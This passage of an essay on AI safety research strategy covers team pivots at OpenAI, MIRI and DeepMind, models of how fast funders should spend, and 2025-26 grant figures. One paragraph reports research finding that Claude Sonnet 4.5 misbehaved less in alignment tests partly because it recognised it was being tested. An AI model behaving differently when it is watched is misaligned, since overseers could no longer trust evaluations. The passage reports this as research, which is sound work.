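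Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, thanked Leike and called for tight feedback loops and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean putting much more emphasis on testing models in development than on theory for later ones. None of them blamed disappointing results or a shorter deadline. March's argument may explain part of what happened, since products bring returns sooner than research on superintelligence. But Sutskever had also voted to remove Altman in November 2023, and most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse afterwards, so we can't separate these causes from this case alone.

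OpenAI kept the team's main idea after the team ended. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, eight months after the original four years run out, and that researcher is also meant to advance alignment. The problem is still open, and *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Given the team's experience, a funder that pays a company to explore could specify the yearly amount of computing power in the contract.

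MIRI changed course because it lost hope in its research. It had concentrated on agent foundations from 2013 and on more engineering-heavy research from 2017. In December 2020, Nate Soares wrote that the newer research had "largely failed", meaning that neither Soares nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans, and in 2023 it prioritized policy and communications over research.

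MIRI said it made the final change mainly because it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because policymakers and the public were taking the danger more seriously than it had expected. It still thought its policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of. One person at MIRI disagreed, arguing that MIRI had a greater advantage in research in the medium to long term.

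This was a switch from one long shot to another. MIRI hopes for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, which would also give researchers more time to pursue the first. In the engineers' example, every extra year before the deadline increases the advantage of exploring by 0.4. Money can limit exploration too. According to a summary of *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024), MIRI then had enough reserves for two years, far less time than its researchers expected to have before AGI.

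Google DeepMind's interpretability team kept exploring, but in smaller steps. By December 2025 it had moved from hoping to reverse-engineer neural networks completely to working on problems it could test on current models. The team's post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, mentions short timelines as one reason, because the team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and particularly values results within two to five. But the team would want faster feedback even if AGI were 20 years away. It also changed direction because it was disappointed with progress on its original goal and because newer models gave it more realistic behaviour to study.

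Slow feedback can waste research time. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that try to split a model's internal activity into parts people can understand, but felt it had learned little in the first six months about whether they could do what it hoped. It had been measuring how accurately they reconstructed the model's activity, without knowing how much accuracy would be enough. It learned far more from practical tests. For example, it had expected the tools to help detectors work in unfamiliar situations, but this mostly turned out to be false.

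Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites research at Anthropic as an example of the approach Nanda's team now prefers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to misbehave in 0% of alignment tests, partly because it could recognise that it was being tested. When researchers weakened that recognition by adjusting the model's internal activity, the figure rose to about 8%. The simple method that worked best was based on a single pair of prompts.

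The team now tries to find out within two weeks whether an idea is promising, and advises researchers to extend that period only once unless they have found a practical test. But short trials can miss good ideas. The post describes a project by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic that began with a vague question about a model's assistant persona. The researchers worked for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a pattern inside the model that seemed to correspond to the persona. A strict two-week limit might have ended the project, although the post argues that Lindsey's team could take more risks because it had good judgement and early access to new models.

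How long a trial should last depends on how much time is left. The engineers could test their new approach with a six-month trial that always recognises success or a two-week trial that misses half the successes. For a single idea, the two-week trial is better if less than about 1.9 years remain, and the longer one is better if more time remains. A team with many ideas to test would have more use for quick trials.

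*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal reply from a researcher at OpenAI, argues for continuing because AGI will probably look very different from current models, so researchers need knowledge that applies beyond them. It also reports recent progress. In 2022, a famous explanation of one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen of a model's attention heads, each with 64 channels. Newer methods can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but only in models built to be easier to understand.

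The two sides also differ on whether researchers explore too little. In the example with ten groups, each explores too little because most of the benefit goes to others. The DeepMind team thinks some people should do curiosity-driven science, but expects too many to choose it because they enjoy it. Both could be true of different fields, or of different parts of interpretability. The team admits it finds it hard to tell how crowded the ambitious work is, so a funder should find out how many people are already doing it before paying for more.

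## How fast funders should spend, and what they fund now

Unlike researchers' time, unspent money can earn a return. But saved money will do little for alignment once the deadline has passed, so a foundation has to decide how much to spend each year as well as what to spend it on.

If investments return 8.5% a year and the hazard rate is 5%, a dollar saved for a year is worth an average of 1.085 × 0.95, or about $1.03. If the hazard rate is 15%, it is worth about $0.92. On this calculation alone, a funder should save everything at the 5% hazard rate and spend everything at once at the 15% rate.

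Diminishing returns favour spreading a budget over several years instead of spending it all at once. Suppose doubling a year's budget produces only 23% more research, because good researchers are scarce and new teams take time to organise. Research output then grows with spending to the power of 0.3. Spending $10 million in one year produces 10^0.3, or 2.0 units, while spending $5 million a year for two years produces 3.2. Even with a 50% chance that the deadline arrives before the second year's work can help, the slower plan produces 2.4 useful units on average.

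### Money, research and influence

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) combines these considerations in one model. In the model, a single funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder can save, pay for research, or pay for influence over the people developing AI. A computer searches for the spending schedule that gives AGI the best chance of going well.

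The stock of money, M, changes at the rate

rM − x − y,

where x is yearly spending on research and y is yearly spending on influence. The growth rate r starts at 20%, because it includes new donors as well as investment returns, and falls towards 8.5%.

The stock of research, R, changes at the rate

x^0.3 − 0.03R.

The last term accounts for research going out of date. Influence grows with y^0.2, so its returns diminish faster, and half of it disappears in less than three years as other companies and advisers take over. Those who already have influence can gain more of it more easily, but competition eventually makes it 50 times as expensive as it was in 2015.

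Research and influence together determine the funder's preparedness, S. If AGI arrives, the chance that it goes well follows a logistic curve with input k(S − S₀), where S₀ is the preparedness needed for a 50% chance and k sets how steep the curve is. The model weights this chance by the probability that AGI arrives at each date, and discounts later successes by 2% a year because another catastrophe might come first.

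An easy problem is one that would have had a 25% chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022. The chance is 10% for a medium problem and 4% for a hard one. The table shows the best average share of its money for a funder to spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

| Difficulty | Median AGI date 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
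| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

If the problem is hard and AGI is probably far away, early spending achieves little because the funder stays on the flat bottom of the curve. Saving until it can afford to reach the steep part works better. If AGI is near, the funder has no time to save. The spending rates are also less drastic than they look, because a funder whose money grows by 20% a year can spend 12% and still get richer.

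The speed of spending matters most when time is short. Compared with spending 4% every year, the best schedule improves the result by 39% for a problem of medium difficulty with a median forecast of 2030, but by less than 2% for a hard problem with a median forecast of 2050.

The medians in the table's columns were 8, 18 and 28 years away when Cook and Corlouer wrote, so a funder using the table in December 2026 needs to compare years remaining, not calendar dates. Ord's median of 2038 is 12 years away, which falls between the first two columns and suggests spending between 12% and 30% a year on a medium problem. The table doesn't cover a median of 2029, only three years away, but its pattern suggests an even higher rate.

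The model rarely supports saving for a late scenario when AGI will probably come early. In the example where it does, the chance of success starts at 0.1%, later spending can raise it steeply, and the discount rate is only 0.5%. So pessimism about early AGI usually isn't enough to justify holding money back.

Spending in the model is faster than in the standard case if research is highly serial, which bears directly on the mathematicians. It is also faster if many people can work in parallel, which is easier to understand. Cook and Corlouer found the serial result surprising and left it for later work, so a funder shouldn't rely on it.

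### Money kept for a late warning

If people got a clear warning that AGI was months away, the funder would in principle want to spend everything it had left. Cook and Corlouer assumed that it could spend only part of its money in time, because it might doubt the warning, be unable to sell its investments, or fail to get payments out quickly enough. A six-month warning in which it spent 10% of its money improved the result by 36%, and a one-year warning in which it spent 20% improved it by 56%.

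The warning made the best schedule spend more beforehand, even though it might seem like a reason to keep a large reserve. This is probably because late money buys little. In the model, doubling last-minute research spending produces only 3.5% more research, while starting with twice as much research makes the last-minute work 23% more productive. The engineers' monitor might be useful in such an emergency if they had already tested it, but a foundation with $50 million and no monitor would struggle to buy one in six months.

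The size of these gains depends on an arbitrary choice of units. The model raises spending to the power of 0.3 before the warning and 0.05 after it. If spending is measured in millions of dollars, $10 million counts as 10 and produces 2.0 units of research before the warning and 1.1 after it. If spending is measured in billions, $10 million counts as 0.01 and produces 0.25 units before and 0.79 after, so late spending appears three times as productive as early spending. Cook and Corlouer used millions, which at least makes late spending less productive, but the 36% and 56% are still unreliable. The spending rates in the table don't have this problem because they assume no warning.

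### One funder or many

The right spending rate for the whole field may be wrong for any one funder. Suppose funders together have $10 billion and should spend 12% of it, or $1.2 billion, this year. A funder with $100 million should then spend all of its money if the others will spend $1.1 billion, and none if they will spend $1.3 billion.

The other funders may also adjust their own spending in response. If they cut their grants by a dollar for every dollar our funder gives, its money adds nothing to this year's total and leaves them more to spend later. Choosing how fast to spend is then a game between funders, which is much harder to solve than a single funder's plan. The single-funder model is a reasonable approximation if funders share a goal and coordinate, or if one of them provides most of the money.

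Cook and Corlouer thought the most important thing their model left out was research that other people would do anyway, especially if AGI is far off. The model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook had sometimes spent only five minutes on an estimate. When Cook later allowed for uncertainty about nearly all of them, the best fixed spending rate was only 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These results came from few simulations, but they are a reason not to treat 35% as a precise target. Even these lower rates were above what funders were spending in 2022, which Cook and Corlouer estimated was at most 3%.

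### A model that never goes above 5%

In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, Michael Dickens arrived at lower spending rates. His model assumes that nobody knows how much research is needed to make AGI safe, and that a group of donors decides once a decade how much to spend. Under this model, even if the median AGI date is ten years away, the donors should spend 5% of their money a year in the first decade. If the median is around 2050, they should spend at most about 3% a year. If it is 100 years away, they should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year.

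The difference comes mainly from what the donors want. Cook and Corlouer's funder cares only whether AGI goes well, so leftover money is worthless. Dickens's donors also value what they can do with their money afterwards, measured by the logarithm of the amount left, and get nothing if everyone dies. An earlier draft that left out this value recommended spending much faster, and sometimes recommended spending everything at a particular point.

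For example, suppose donors with 100 units of money could spend half to raise the chance of survival from 50% to 58%. Cook and Corlouer's funder would do so. In Dickens's model, the expected value would fall from 0.5 × ln(100), or 2.30, to 0.58 × ln(50), or 2.27, so the donors would refuse. The choice of unit matters here too, because the model treats having one unit left as no better than extinction. If the same fortune counted as 1,000 smaller units, the donors would accept.

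Our funder's money is for alignment, so Cook and Corlouer's goal fits it better. A foundation that also pays for malaria treatment has other good uses for its money, so its best spending rate may be lower. It would still have to decide whether money will be much use to anyone after transformative AI, which Dickens leaves open.

### Spending people's time

In reply to a comment, Dickens adapted the model to how people should divide their time between doing research and recruiting and training others. In that version, if the field had 1% of the labour it was likely to need, capacity grew by 20% a year, and the median date was 2050, everyone should build capacity until 2050 and only then start direct research. Dickens wasn't sure this was the right way to model people, who can keep working for decades after being trained.

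Cook and Corlouer's second model makes a similar comparison. The funder has a growing stock of skills, people and trust, and can use some of it each year on work that helps immediately but soon goes out of date, such as putting safety ideas into practice on current systems. If the median forecast for AGI is 2030, the funder should use 5–10% of the stock each year, and if it is 2040 or 2050, no more than about 3%. These low figures depend on assuming that AGI has almost no chance of arriving in the first few years, which many forecasters would now reject. Both models support training people when AGI is decades away, but neither is a good guide for a funder who sees a serious chance of AGI by 2029.

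### What better timelines are worth

If spending should depend so much on timelines, a funder might pay for better forecasts before anything else. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) estimates how much this could help, using two forecasts with medians of 2027 and 2039. A funder who moved from near certainty in the later forecast to near certainty in the earlier one, and changed its spending to match, would improve its result by about 40%. The opposite correction would improve it by about 20%.

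These figures suggest that wrongly expecting AGI to come late is the worse mistake. However, Cook writes in discussing the results that people who are wrongly confident in short timelines have more to gain, so it is unclear which mistake is worse.

Small corrections to the probability of the early forecast gained much less. Those under ten percentage points made little or no difference, and even a move from 40% to 60% hardly mattered. A funder near 50% should therefore probably spend its next $100,000 on grants instead of forecasts. A funder that is 95% sure of either forecast may be the least inclined to check whether it is wrong, but it has more to gain from doing so.

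### Holding shares that rise with AI

A funder can also prepare for different timelines through its investments. Mission hedging means holding assets that will be worth more in the scenarios where money does the most good. For a funder worried about fast AI progress, those assets might include shares in AI companies and chipmakers.

Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and a dollar does twice as much good if progress is fast. An ordinary fund grows to 1.3 times its value either way. AI shares double if progress is fast and fall to 0.6 times their value if it is slow, so their average return matches the fund's. Per dollar invested, the ordinary fund yields 0.5 × 1.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.3 × 1, or 1.95 units of good. The AI shares yield 0.5 × 2 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 1, or 2.3, which is 18% more.

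If a dollar did twice as much good under slow progress instead, the AI shares would do 18% less good than the fund. This is plausible, since hiring may be too slow for money to achieve much before the very earliest deadlines. That is partly why Forethought advises funders to concentrate on scenarios closer to 2035.

The shares might also fall just when the funder needs the money. AI could advance quickly while a serious accident, a government pause or a rival's success cuts their price. In the example, the ordinary fund would be better if, given fast progress, the shares had more than a 25% chance of falling to 0.6 times their value. A funder can reduce this risk by owning shares in several companies and by selling some while prices are high, but selling gives up part of the hedge.

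The field as a whole is already heavily exposed to AI share prices. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that much of the next money for independent safety work will come from shares in the companies it examines. If those shares fall, funding for this work could shrink while the need for it grows. A small funder who expects large donations from AI shareholders might do more good by holding other assets, so that it can keep paying researchers if those donations don't arrive.

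### Spending in 2025 and 2026

The largest funder is already spending much faster than when Cook and Corlouer wrote. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

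The *AI safety funder bulletin* compares funders, but many of its figures are estimates, and it counts some money twice when one funder gives through another. Its 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the organisation's own because the two totals cover different sets of grants.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
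| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $20 million |

These funders' total rose from about $0.5 billion to about $1.8 billion in a year. Coefficient Giving provides more than half of it, so the single-funder model may be a fair approximation for its decisions.

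Whether $1 billion a year is the right amount depends on how much the organisation has set aside for AI, which it doesn't say. Cook and Corlouer assumed that at least a sixth of its $17.8 billion in 2021, or about $3 billion, was for AI risk. Spending $1 billion a year would use about a third of that sum annually, close to their fastest schedule. If the sum is now $10 billion, the rate is 10%.

The organisation wants to spend quickly because it thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and because it wants other organisations to be ready to use a wave of new donations. Since hiring and planning take time, it would rather pay those organisations to expand now than in two years.

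Grantmakers' time may limit spending more than money does. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, says that a new grantmaker would probably distribute more than $30 million in the first year, and that without one the money usually goes unspent for another year. A commenter doubted this and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. The reply was that some of them might be waiting for review, seeking other funders, or offering work that was good but not good enough to fund. The disagreement matters for the spending models because a funder can't spend at a best rate of 30% if its staff can only assess enough grants to spend 15%.

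### The money that may come next

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 valued the company at $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price. Many employees may give too, but they can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring.

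Anthropic is also committing 5% of its shares, about $75 billion at the same price, to a fund of its own, subject to stockholder approval. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value. The announcement mentions donations to nonprofits and help for workers who lose out to AI, but doesn't promise any of the fund to alignment. Anthropic does its safety research in-house.

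The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to health research and AI resilience, which means reducing the risks of AI. The foundation hadn't said how quickly it would spend the money when The Hill published *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits*. It has since promised at least $1 billion over a year across all its programmes, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.

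Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees had about $370 billion for philanthropy. Giving away 10% a year would produce $37 billion, and putting 5% of that into AI safety would double the 2026 total. But the donors may prefer other causes or give more slowly. Alexander Berger said in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that his organisation had "basically no idea" how much it would receive.

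The prospect of this money is a reason for a small funder to spend sooner. If returns are logarithmic and yearly spending doubles from $1.8 billion to $3.6 billion, an extra dollar does half as much good after the increase as before it. A year or two of interest won't make up for that. A funder should still keep enough to support its existing teams for a while if the new donors are late.

### Near-term and long-term shares

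None of these funders publishes how it splits its money between near-term and long-term work. Coefficient Giving's $351 million for 2025 includes security and field-building as well as research. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* puts the technical AI safety team's grants at more than $150 million of that total.

A few large grants from 2026 show why a division is difficult.

| Recipient | Amount | Length | Purpose |
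|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | Not stated | Alignment theory and experiments, with AI help |
| Redwood Research | Over $70 million | 2 years | Technical safety research, including AI control |
| Epoch AI | $68 million | 3 years | Tracking AI progress and its economic effects |
| Jacob Tsimerman's institute | $10 million at first | Not stated | Getting leading mathematicians to work on AI safety |

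Redwood's control work is mostly near-term. Epoch AI doesn't do alignment research, but its data may help people plan it. Tsimerman's institute probably counts as long-term work, because new researchers will need time to learn the problems.

Resolution, founded by researchers in June 2026, could go in either group. It studies the kind of theory that might take people many years, but wants to finish much sooner with the help of AI systems. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, it says superintelligence might arrive in the next few years. It will receive a base of $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. Long-term work gets about 55% of the money in the table if this grant is counted as long-term, and about 3% if it is counted as near-term.

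You can't tell from a grant's length whether it funds near-term or long-term work. A two-year grant might pay for a finished tool or for the first two years of a ten-year programme. Public grants are just as hard to classify. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced £27 million for projects in fields including mathematics, economics and learning theory, an average of about £450,000 each. One project at Stanford aims to make the results of training more predictable, and that work could take years to affect how companies build AI.

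But the programme's terms suit researchers who can report steady progress. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets no standard project length, but recipients are normally paid monthly for work already done and must report on milestones. That would be awkward for our mathematicians if their first definition failed after eight months. They also couldn't count on a second chance to apply. In February 2026 the UK government promised another round for the summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely this year. The institute does expect to offer other academic grants.

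### Whether early or late deadlines are neglected

Coefficient Giving has a team that looks for projects that would be especially helpful if transformative AI arrives soon, and its largest technical safety grant went to a group that is trying to work quickly. This gives some support to Ord's view that people in the field already do a lot to prepare for early AI.

This evidence doesn't show that funders have neglected the possibility that AI comes late. Coefficient Giving thinks most of its work is worth doing even in that case, and its other AI teams plan for a range of timelines. None of the four large grants clearly pays for five or more years of human research, but all four come from a post about urgency, which would naturally feature fast-moving projects. The totals also leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety research, much of which probably concerns current models.

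Cotton-Barratt's argument also holds despite the rise in funding. If the funders in the bulletin spend $0.5 billion in 2025 and $1.8 billion a year from 2026 on, they will have spent about $6 billion by the end of 2028 and about $24 billion by the end of 2038. If all of that money helped with either deadline, about four times as much would go toward a 2038 deadline as toward a 2028 one. An extra dollar would therefore do more good for the earlier deadline, if both were equally likely and the dollar arrived in time. Further growth in spending would widen the gap, but money aimed only at today's models would narrow it, because that money might do nothing for a 2038 deadline.

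Funders could record when they expect each grant to have its first real effect, and when they would expect that effect without help from better AI. For Resolution, the first date might be 2028 and the second 2035. Publishing both dates would show how much of the field's long-term work depends on AI systems becoming good researchers.

Our funder can start checking whether either project is neglected without waiting for those records. The mathematicians need only about $1 million a year, so they could apply to Resolution, which has a small budget for grants to other researchers. The engineers could ask Redwood whether it is already building a similar monitor. If Resolution liked the theory but turned it down because seven years was too long, that would be better evidence that slow work is neglected than any of the totals.
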